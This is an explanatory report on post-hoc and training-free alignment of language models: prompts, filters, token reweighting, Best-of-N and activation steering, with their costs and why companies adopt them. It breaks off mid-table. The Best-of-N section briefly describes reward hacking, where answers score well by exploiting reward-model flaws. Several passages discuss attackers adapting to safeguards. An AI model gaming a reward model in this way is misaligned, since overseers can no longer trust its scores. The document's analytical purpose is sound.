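# Why training-free and post-hoc alignment methods are adopted faster in industry, and whether validation keeps up

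## What post-hoc interventions are and what counts as adopting one

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Alignment is the work of making its answers useful, lawful and safe. Developers can do this by retraining the model, which changes the weights. Retraining includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts are scored. Developers can also leave the weights alone and add something after training, such as standing instructions, a rule for choosing words or a second program that checks the answer. These additions are called post-hoc interventions. Some are training-free in the strict sense, which means that adding them requires no training of either the main model, which answers the user, or any other part.

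Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, list rapid deployment among the situations that suit training-free methods, along with tight budgets and models whose weights the user cannot access. This advice to practitioners doesn't show whether companies adopt these methods faster than retraining, or whether they test them well enough before relying on them.

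### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on a language model, and a customer types a question about a blocked card. The bank's software puts a system prompt before the question, with standing instructions on tone, permitted topics and when to hand over to a member of staff. It may also add documents from the bank's own files. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for the company's programming interface, states that instructions from the developer or the system take precedence over the user's text. The model learns to follow this order of precedence in training, but it can fail to do so. A filter may also check the input before the main model processes it. The simplest filters search the text for forbidden words or patterns, and ones that need more computation use another language model to judge it.

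The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the main model turns them into activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from the activations without changing them. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations, so every later layer computes from the shifted values.

The model's last layer outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes how a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, which the system uses to draw the next token at random. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Three candidate tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A setting called temperature divides the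 logits before softmax is applied, and at a temperature of 0.5 the same three tokens get about 87%, 12% and 2%. Reweighting also acts just before the draw, but it makes each candidate more or less likely according to a score for how desirable that token is. Temperature does not depend on what a token means, so it is more a sampling setting than an alignment method.

The system appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. Best-of-N runs the whole cycle N times and returns the answer a scoring model rates highest. Finally, the output filter reads the complete or partial answer, with or without the question, and passes, flags or blocks it.

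Live products combine these steps. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade in which a probe that takes little compute screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier that takes more compute examines the question and answer together in the exchanges the probe flags. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a guide to its live safeguards, describes a loop back to the start of the pipeline. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. Anthropic calls this "response steering", although it changes the prompt and not the activations.

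### Before, during and after decoding

Pan and colleagues sort methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the token-by-token generation just described. Pre-decoding methods change or check the input. One of the survey's examples, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three sample exchanges before the question, so that a model with no alignment training answers much as a fine-tuned one would. In-decoding methods, which include steering and reweighting, adjust activations or token scores, or search among partial answers, while the model generates. Post-decoding methods filter or correct the output text.

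Other overviews classify these methods differently. *Inference-Time Steering for Safety*, a 2025 tutorial from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference, separates training, inference and post-inference, and groups system prompts with steering vectors. The preprint *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) sorts methods by depth into controls around the model, manipulations inside it, and arrangements of several models. The boundaries between the survey's own categories are also unclear, since it puts a tree-search version of Best-of-N under in-decoding and a sentence-level version under post-decoding.

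A larger difficulty is that Pan and colleagues use "training-free" for methods that avoid heavy retraining of the main model, even if they train another model. Their survey includes Aligner, a post-decoding method that trains a separate model to correct the first one's answers, and HarmAug, a pre-decoding method that trains a small guard model to imitate a large one. The taxonomy classifies methods by when they act, not by how much work they require beforehand, and any comparison of adoption speed depends on that work.

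### What someone has to train

Alignment methods fall into three classes according to the preparation they need: those that train nothing, those that train only an added part, and those that retrain the model. The table lists the main techniques by class.

| Technique | Where it acts | What someone trains | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Ahead of the user's text | Nothing | Text |
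| Filter made of fixed rules, or a general model with a prompt | Input or output | Nothing | Text |
| Filter built as a dedicated classifier | Input or output | The filter | Text |
| Best-of-N | Complete answers | Usually the scoring model | Text |
| Reweighting | Token probabilities | Nothing, or a scoring model | Token probabilities and control of the draw |
| Steering | Activations | Nothing, if the vector comes from simple averages | Activations |
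| Probe | Activations | The probe | Activations |
| Retraining | Weights | The main model | Weights, or a fine-tuning service |

Filters appear twice because the two kinds take very different amounts of work to build, though a product description might well call either one "a filter". Anthropic's guide for customers, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, suggests having a small general model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify each user message as harmful or not before it reaches the main model. An engineer could set that up without training anything. By contrast, Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples that it generated from a written list of rules.

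gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI trained to apply whatever written policy its operator supplies, falls somewhere between them. The filter is trained, but the operator can change the policy by editing a document. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better, and suggests that it may be worth taking the time to build one where the risks are more complex.

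Steering can also fall into different classes, depending on whether the method includes a trained part. The usual steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, so it can be computed without training. But the ACL tutorial notes that most safety methods of this kind add a trained probe and steer only when it classifies a prompt as unsafe, to avoid making the model less helpful on safe prompts. One system in the tutorial, SafeSwitch, also trains an extra output component for refusals, which adds about 6% to the original model's parameters.

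Circuit breakers and pruning are borderline cases. Circuit breakers divert the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful, and the tutorial lists them among inference-time methods. But building one involves training a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that modify the main model's weight matrices. Chauvin and colleagues treat LoRA as a form of fine-tuning, which would put circuit breakers with retraining. Pruning deletes some of the weights, and the 2026 preprint classifies it as an inference-time control. It is not post-hoc in the sense used here because it alters the weights, but without further training it is not retraining either.

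### Who can use which method

Not every company can use every technique in the table, because companies differ in their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside evaluators, and the same levels can describe customers' access. Black-box access lets a person send queries and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations or token probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune. The laboratory that makes a model has white-box access and can use every technique in the table. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines can in practice do the same, if it has the staff.

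*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also uses the label "grey-box", but for a company that buys access through an interface. This customer holds the prompts, logs, document stores and records of what the software did, but not the weights or training data. It can therefore control much of what surrounds the model, but cannot steer the model or attach a probe.

Token probabilities are the doubtful middle ground, and the evidence on them is mixed:

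- Chauvin and colleagues requested them from the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and 23% returned them, with between 5 and 20 candidates per token.
- *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and DeepSeek as offering up to 20.
- Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that most commercial providers now reveal the probability of the chosen token only and no longer let users bias the logits, perhaps because researchers had used these features to work out the size of secret models.
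- OpenAI's general reference page still lists token probabilities as an optional output, yet OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells customers who move to its newest models to leave out the request for them, and the temperature setting too.

A customer who can see the probabilities of twenty candidate tokens but cannot change them has little use for reweighting. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses token probabilities for a different purpose, but reports that its method applies most directly to open-weight models for much the same reason.

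The two overviews of the field disagree about whether decoding methods work on proprietary models. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* classes them as black-box techniques that do, while Pan and colleagues mark every in-decoding method as unusable on closed models. Current interfaces support Pan and colleagues on reweighting, but their verdict is too strict for plain Best-of-N, since any customer can request ten answers and score them.

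A bank that uses a system prompt and a filter may have chosen them over retraining because they were quicker, or it may have had no other option. A count of adoptions that mixes such customers with laboratories will make post-hoc methods look preferred even where the adopter had no choice.

### When a method counts as adopted, and when as validated

Adoption here means documented use of a method in a product that serves real users. To check a claim of adoption, a reader needs a named company, a named product, a date and a document recording that the method was in use. Demonstrations and internal tests do not qualify. Neither does shadow deployment, in which a company runs a safeguard on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide offers customers ready-made prompts for adjusting the model's style and persistence. This is evidence that prompting is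 available and that OpenAI encourages it, but not that any particular customer uses those prompts.

In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that a set of "prompted or specially fine-tuned" Claude models served as its real-time classifiers. This shows that Anthropic had adopted filters by that date, but not that training-free filters in particular had spread, because Anthropic did not specify how many of the models needed training.

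Validation means evidence that a method does what its operator relies on it to do, gathered under conditions like those in which it is used. Good benchmark scores may not be enough. Pan and colleagues tested several methods on one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with fixed sets of harmful, adversarial and harmless prompts. RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of a request and checks whether the model still answers, raised the share of adversarial prompts handled safely from 37.6% to 98%, but it also raised refusals of harmless questions from about 5% to 36%. These results are useful for comparing methods, but a bank could not rely on them, because its customers ask different questions of a different model, and an attacker who knows the defence will not stick to a fixed list of prompts.

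Anthropic's evidence for its newer classifiers comes closer. The company reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system, and that it ran for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacks help measure whether the safeguard stops determined users, and the month of traffic helps measure how often it interferes with ordinary ones. A safeguard needs both kinds of test because it can pass one and fail the other.

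It also matters which parts of the system were tested. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that it ran a set of difficult safety evaluations "without system-level safeguards" to check the model's underlying behaviour. Those results provide evidence about the model's training but don't show whether the filters around it work. Validation can also become outdated. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected likely changes at several providers, including nine across the 14 endpoints they tracked at the hosting company Fireworks. Some changes may have been only new hardware or software, but a customer who had tuned a system prompt to the old behaviour would have had no simple way to know.

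### Three questions and the evidence for them

The subject involves three questions: whether companies adopt post-hoc methods faster than retraining, why they would, and whether adoption outpaces validation. These need separate answers because post-hoc methods could spread slowly and still be badly tested, or spread quickly because they are easy to test.

The natural way to measure adoption speed is to count the time from a method's publication to its first documented use in a product. For retraining methods, the date of first use is often hidden, because a new model comes with many training changes at once and the developer may describe few of them. System prompt edits can be just as hard to date, because developers may not announce them.

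No single kind of evidence covers all three questions. Engineering and economic theory can explain why a company would prefer one approach, but can't show that the company took it. Surveys and interviews record what practitioners say they use and why, though the results depend on who replied and how they understood terms like "guardrail". Dated case histories can measure the time from paper to product, but only for methods that reached a product and that someone wrote about. Measurements from deployed systems give error rates and costs on real traffic, and nearly always come from the company that built the safeguard. Controlled experiments can isolate what a method does and test it against attackers who adapt, though under conditions that differ from those in an actual product. An incident report can establish that a safeguard failed in a particular case, but not how often it fails. Written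 safety frameworks show what a company has promised to check before it relies on a safeguard, but other evidence is needed to establish whether it kept the promise.

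## How prompts, reweighting and steering change a model's output

Prompts change the text a model reads, steering changes the activations it computes from that text, and reweighting changes the final token probabilities. Each method has a setting that someone must choose by trial and error, such as the wording of a prompt or the strength of a steering vector, and the label "training-free" omits this work.

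### Prompts

A system prompt works because the probability of each new token depends on everything before it, including the developer's instructions. One typical safety prompt, a baseline in *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024), begins "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant". It continues with instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content and not to give false information when the model doesn't know the answer. Another baseline in the paper is an instruction to put safety ahead of helpfulness, with a sample answer that starts by stating that the question is safe.

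Instructions like these rely on earlier training. Meta trained its Llama 2 Chat models to adapt their answers to the system prompt, as Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues note in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). A base model has only been trained to continue text. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave the base model Llama 3.1 8B a safety prompt. The model refused 14.3% of harmful requests with the prompt and 16.9% without it.

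Examples in a prompt give a base model a pattern to continue. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used this idea in URIAL, which they introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's choice of words. They took answers from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model and, at each position, gave the preceding text to the base version. The base model's first choice matched the fine-tuned model's token 77.7% of the time, and that token was among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences came early in the answer and involved stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot".

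Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a style of answering, which a prompt could supply instead. URIAL's three sample answers therefore all acknowledge the question, give some background, list the points in detail and end with a summary that includes safety disclaimers. On 1,000 test instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat two fine-tuned models of the time, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. The word-by-word comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model was always continuing text the fine-tuned model had written. The few tokens that fine-tuning did change also include those that begin a refusal, which matter most for safety.

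A self-reminder wraps the user's question in instructions. In the version that *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests, the text before the question tells the model to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content, and the text after it repeats the message, starting with "Remember". The model therefore processes the developer's instruction last before it answers. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, in which the model writes feedback on its previous answer and the software adds this feedback to later prompts. A company that reads test results for "self-reminders" has to check which method the testers ran.

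In self-critique, a model checks and revises its own output. The software asks for a draft, sends it back with an instruction to look for breaches of the rules, and then asks for a revision. The user sees only the last version, but the company pays for up to three rounds of generation. RAIN, a method in the survey by Pan and colleagues, applies a similar check within a single answer. The model evaluates what it has generated so far, and the system rewinds and tries again if the evaluation is unfavourable. Both methods depend on the model recognising a bad answer. Chawla and colleagues argue that RAIN fails on models that have lost their safety training, because such models no longer produce the warning signals that would trigger a rewind.

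### The tilted distribution

Suppose the bank's assistant has three possible replies to a customer, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A scoring model, or reward model, gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Reweighting multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(w × reward)

Here exp means e raised to the power in brackets, w sets the strength of the reweighting, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the products are divided by their total to give probabilities. With w = 1, the three products are about 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, and their total is about 2.79. The new probabilities are about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the base model's least likely reply is now the most likely. With w = 3, its probability would be about 0.93, and with w = 0, all three probabilities would stay the same. Researchers call the result a tilted distribution.

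The exponential form follows from a trade-off. A developer wants a high average reward but also wants to stay close to the base model to keep its general abilities. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over answers drawn from the new distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and about 0.32 in the example with w = 1. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues show in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) that the tilted distribution with w = 1/β maximises average reward minus β times the divergence.

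Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of retraining a model on people's preferences, maximises the same quantity. Retraining and reweighting can therefore target the same distribution. Retraining builds it into the weights once, while reweighting approximates it with extra computation on every request.

Nobody can compute the tilted distribution exactly for real answers, because that would require summing over every text the model could write. Practical methods either apply the tilt one token at a time or draw a few complete answers and choose among them.

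### Guiding each token

Token-level guidance adds w times a reward to the logarithm of each candidate token's probability and then applies softmax. This gives the same tilted form, but the reward now has to apply to an unfinished answer. A reply that begins "Sharing your PIN is" could end in good or bad advice. An exact calculation would have to average over all possible endings, which Chittepu and colleagues point out is intractable. Token-level guidance is therefore a heuristic, and the complete answers may not follow the intended distribution.

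A reward model trained only on complete answers may also misjudge partial ones. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that stable guidance requires reward models carefully designed for the token level.

The reward often has to cover two conflicting aims, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Developers commonly set the balance by hand. Chittepu and colleagues replace the single reward with helpfulness minus λ times a harm score, and choose λ on a small set of sample prompts. Their software estimates the average harm of the tilted answers at a given λ, then raises λ if the average is above the developer's limit and lowers it if the average is below. Average harm never rises as λ grows, so a simple search finds the right value. Individual answers can still exceed the limit because it applies only to the average, and the average may exceed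 it too if customers' questions differ from the sample prompts.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

A second language model can take the place of a reward model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) compares a model from before and after fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. For each candidate token, the method divides the later version's probability by the earlier one's, then picks the token with the highest ratio. This amplifies whatever the model learned from fine-tuning.

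On its own, the rule would favour improbable tokens. A token whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10 and would rank above one whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability in the fine-tuned version is at least a set fraction of the top token's. It adds no new training, but it can't replace retraining because it needs a retrained model to start with.

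ALIGNBEAM is for companies that have fine-tuned a model for a field such as medicine or finance and weakened its safety training in the process. Chawla and colleagues run a small, general-purpose model with intact safety training next to the specialist. They call the small model the anchor and mix the two models' probabilities for each candidate token:

mixed score = α × anchor's probability + (1 − α) × specialist's probability

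Suppose that, for the first word of a reply to a harmful request, the specialist assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Sure" and 0.1 to "Sorry", while the anchor assigns them 0.1 and 0.8. With α at its default of 0.5, the scores are 0.40 for "Sure" and 0.45 for "Sorry". If these were the only candidates, "Sorry" would have a probability of about 0.53.

Models from different families usually split text into different tokens, so ALIGNBEAM can't match their token lists directly. It converts each of the anchor's 50 most likely tokens to plain text, then encodes that text with the specialist's tokenizer. About 12% of the anchor's tokens have no single-token equivalent in the specialist's vocabulary, and the default version drops them.

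To generate an answer, the system first takes the three highest-scoring opening tokens from the mixture and extends each with mixed probabilities, usually to six tokens. The specialist then finishes all three answers alone. A small judge model rates them for harm from 1 to 5 and returns the safest.

Six tokens can be enough because the first few words of an answer mostly determine whether the model refuses. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changes the start of an answer most. But six tokens were not enough for a mathematics model, which began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so Chawla and colleagues extended its mixed opening to 20 tokens.

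Averaged over five pairs of models, ALIGNBEAM raised refusals on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 38% to 92%. On WildJailbreak, which uses longer prompts to disguise the request, it raised them only from about 20% to 21%. The method also passes on the anchor's tendency to refuse harmless requests. On one test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals rose from about 6% to 40%.

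Forcing the answer to open with a fixed prefix, a far simpler baseline, did about as well on that model. It produced slightly more refusals than ALIGNBEAM for both harmful and harmless requests. Chawla and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the method. Their results support the idea that the opening tokens matter, but give less support for running a second model to change them.

### Best-of-N

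Best-of-N selects the best of the bank's three replies if at least one of the N draws produces it. With N = 4, the probability of this is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. It selects the worst reply only if all four draws produce it, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06.

| | Reward | Base model | Tilted, w = 1 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |
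| Reply B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Reply C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| KL divergence from base model | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.47 |

For real models the divergence is hard to compute, but it can never exceed log N − (N − 1)/N, where log is the natural logarithm. For N = 4 this is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64, and for N = 16 it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this formula is an upper limit, though many earlier papers had treated it as the exact divergence. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, so its divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely and N is small, because the N draws then rarely repeat.

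Best-of-N is a fairly gentle method, as the limit shows. Going from 4 to 16 answers quadruples the computation needed for generation, but the greatest possible distance from the base model grows only from 0.64 to 1.84. The gains also flatten out. Beirami and colleagues show that the chosen answer scores higher than a single ordinary answer at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16.

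If the divergence is small, the model has probably kept its general abilities, but the reward model may still score wrong answers highest. With more candidates, the method is more likely to find one that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. The method also can't return an answer that the base model doesn't produce. If only one answer in a thousand is acceptable, sixteen draws will include an acceptable answer less than 2% of the time.

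Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, try to get around both limits by intervening while the model generates text. Their system computes how uncertain the model is about each next token and intervenes only where uncertainty is high. It chooses a token to insert using the reward model's gradient, which measures how the reward would change with a different token. The model then continues from the inserted token. The system repeats this process several times and keeps the continuation with the highest reward. Unlike plain Best-of-N, this method requires access to the token probabilities and the reward model's internals, so most customers of closed models cannot use it.

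### Steering

Steering starts from pairs of texts that differ in one trait. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with two answers, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak more informally. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the trait (here, willingness to accept changes) and once by the other letter. They ran both versions through Llama 2 Chat, recorded the activations at the answer letter, subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. Because the question is the same in both versions, most of what is unrelated to the trait cancels out.

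The result is a steering vector v, which the software adds to the activations h at one layer while the model generates:

v = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

h ← h + α × v

An actual steering vector has a thousand or more numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the mean activations are (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 2) without it, v is (2, −1). When α is 0.5, a token's activations change from (0.5, 2) to (1.5, 1.5). A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. The method assumes that models represent traits such as honesty as directions in the space of activations, an assumption researchers call the linear representation hypothesis.

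Choosing the layer and position takes some trial and error. The earlier *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built its vector from a single pair of prompts and found that it worked best in the middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the strongest effect around layer 13 in the smaller of their two models. They add the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Building a vector took them less than five minutes on a single graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. At that scale, steering saves a small amount of computing time.

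The strength α is the hardest setting to choose, because too small a value leaves the behaviour unchanged and too large a value makes the text incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why using a simplified model and checks the results on eleven real ones. As α grows, most tokens related to the target trait rise in probability, peak, and then fall as a few tokens come to dominate. Unrelated tokens peak earlier. Useful strengths lie between the two extremes, where the trait is stronger and the model still has a normal choice of words.

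At very large steering strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the model's next-token probabilities. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before the last step, so when α × v is much larger than h, little remains except the direction of v. With a vector for joy and α at 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and that when the steering strength α is small, the damage grows with the square of α. Halving a small α would then cut the damage to about a quarter. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly, so any change must make its predictions worse. The measurements are more persuasive because the real models showed the same pattern on a million tokens of web text.

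In the theory, the total probability of the target trait keeps rising with the steering strength α. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had another model grade the answers. The trait score rose, peaked at a low to moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. The two results are compatible, because a model can give joyful tokens a high probability and still produce a string of cheerful words instead of a joyful answer. Graded answers are therefore a better guide than trait probability for setting α in a product.

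Published values of α don't carry over between systems, because the effect of a given value depends on the length of the vector and on how many layers and tokens receive it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports coherent answers up to 0.4 and gibberish beyond that, while Panickssery and colleagues show readable answers at 2. Developers also can't predict from the vector itself how well steering will work. Bas and Novak found no relationship between how far apart the two sets of activations were and how well steering worked.

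Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality above a set level. The best strength also varies between prompts, so a value tuned on a few test questions may be wrong for others.

One response is to steer only the tokens that need it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier to separate honest from dishonest activations. The classifier provides the steering direction and a threshold below which tokens are steered. If the threshold is 0 and the target value is 2, a token at −1 moves up by 3 and a token at 0.5 doesn't move. Ordinary steering would move both by the same amount. In long conversations, this method produced much less repetition than steering every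 token.

### Costs and off-switches

Prompts are easy to write, but processing them adds time to each request. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) compares text and vectors as ways of giving a model stored guidance. Adding text raised the prompt processing time from about 63 to 280 milliseconds. Processing took 71 milliseconds with vectors, but computing a fresh vector and its strength for the request took about 208 more, so the totals were almost equal. If the added text is the same every time, as in URIAL, the system can save time by processing it once and reusing the result, but it can't do this when it selects new examples for each question. Very long prompts can also exceed the model's input limit.

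A fixed steering vector adds very little computation, since it requires only one addition for each number it adjusts. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) measured a negligible delay for fixed vectors and a noticeable one for a method that computes a new adjustment at each token. The software that applies the vector can still be slow. In a model that controls robots, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) found that steering added about 31 milliseconds to a 127-millisecond call. Nearly all of the added time came from the mechanism that interrupts the model's computation, so a simpler vector would have made little difference.

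Most of these methods are easy to switch off, because one value of the setting restores the base model exactly. ALIGNBEAM is an exception, because at α = 0 the anchor's probabilities no longer count, but the system still limits the opening tokens to ones the anchor proposed. The operator has to bypass the whole procedure to turn it off. Switching a method off affects only later output. In a conversation already under way, the earlier answers stay in the text the model reads and can still influence it.

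| Method | Access needed | What someone trains | Added cost per request | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with or without examples | Text | Nothing | Processing the extra text, less with caching | Delete the text |
| Self-reminder | Text | Nothing | A few more sentences to process | Send the question unwrapped |
| Self-critique | Text | Nothing | Usually two more rounds of generation | Return the first draft |
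| Token-level reward guidance | Token probabilities and control of the draw | Usually the reward model | Reward scores at every token | Set w to 0 |
| Alignment-aware decoding | Token probabilities of both versions and control of the draw | Nothing beyond the earlier fine-tuning | Running a second model at every token | Use the fine-tuned model alone |
| ALIGNBEAM | Token probabilities of both models and control of the draw | Nothing, if a suitable anchor exists | Roughly 2× overhead with one candidate answer, 5× with three | Bypass the procedure |
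| Best-of-N | Text | Usually the scoring model | N − 1 more answers and N scores | Set N to 1 |
| Steering with a fixed vector | Activations | Nothing, if the vector is a difference of means | Often negligible, but about a quarter more time in the robot model | Set α to 0 |
| Selective steering | Activations | A small classifier | A threshold check at every token, plus the addition | Remove the intervention |

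## Engineering and economic reasons to expect faster adoption

A company might adopt post-hoc methods faster than retraining for at least five reasons: they cost less to start, they are easy to undo, they may be the only methods available, a product team can add them by itself, and they can be ready in time to address an urgent problem. Several of these reasons could apply at once, but they lead to different predictions about which companies adopt which methods, and when.

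### Five explanations and what each predicts

Retraining has a high fixed cost because a company must collect examples, run the training and test the new model before the change reaches any user. In a 2025 customer guide, Anthropic wrote that fine-tuning can take hours or days and needs a lot of labelled data, while a new prompt gives nearly instant results. Pan and colleagues list savings on data and computing among the advantages of training-free methods, but they note that adapters such as LoRA have already made fine-tuning much cheaper to run. For small changes, most of the remaining saving is probably in data and testing.

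Post-hoc methods are also easier to try and to undo. A company can run a filter on a small share of its traffic and remove it if complaints rise. It can also undo retraining if it has kept the old weights, but a new model usually combines many changes, and going back discards all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how quickly a company can revise a filter. The first version, dated June 9, described a new safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. By June 11, Anthropic had changed it to pass flagged requests to an older type of model, Claude Opus. Two days is far too short to retrain and re-test a frontier model. Filters also let Anthropic release one model under two sets of rules. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners without some of Fable 5's filters.

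Customers of closed models may have no choice but to use training-free methods. OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on its developer forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

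Suppliers can also withdraw post-hoc methods. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, newer Claude models reject requests in which the customer writes the first words of the answer. That rules out forced openings, which did about as well as ALIGNBEAM on one model.

Organisational structure may also explain faster adoption, because a product team can edit a prompt or add a filter in its own software, while retraining requires a different team with its own schedule. Anthropic notes that its system prompts and filter settings vary between products and change on a different schedule from its model releases. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show which teams make the changes or whether they could have asked for retraining.

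Finally, some problems need fixing before the next training run. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. The company largely fixed this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer product, and planned to address the cause when training later models. Developers can also change prompts months after launch. Anthropic updated Claude Haiku 4.5's original October 2025 prompt in January 2026 (Willison, 2026).

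| Explanation | Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Low fixed cost | Companies with little traffic choose post-hoc methods, and those with heavy traffic tend to retrain | Companies with heavy traffic keep paying for filters for years |
| Reversibility | Methods that are easy to try and switch off spread fastest, even if they cost more | Companies adopt changes that are hard to undo just as quickly |
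| Access | Companies that hold the weights adopt retraining about as fast as post-hoc methods | The gap is just as large among companies that hold the weights |
| Organisation | The gap is widest where separate teams handle products and training | Companies with a single team for both show the same gap |
| Timing | Post-hoc fixes cluster around launches and incidents, and later training replaces them | Fixes appear at a steady rate and stay in place after retraining |

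Steering is a useful test case because it is cheap and easy to switch off but requires access to activations. Companies that run open-weight models have that access, so if they rarely use steering, low cost and reversibility can't be enough to explain adoption.

Anthropic has used filters for content about chemical and biological weapons with all its recent frontier models. This is hard to explain by low fixed cost alone if those models have heavy traffic, and it doesn't fit the idea that filters are only stopgaps until the next training run. A more likely reason is that Anthropic does not expect training alone to stop determined users.

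### Rogers's five attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised a general theory of adoption in his 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. *Integrating Models of Diffusion and Behavior to Predict Innovation Adoption* lists the five attributes that he thought influence adoption. The table scores four alignment methods on each attribute, with complexity reversed so that a high score always favours adoption. The scores are rough judgements based on how the methods work, not on a survey of adopters.

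| Attribute | Prompt | Filter | Steering | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
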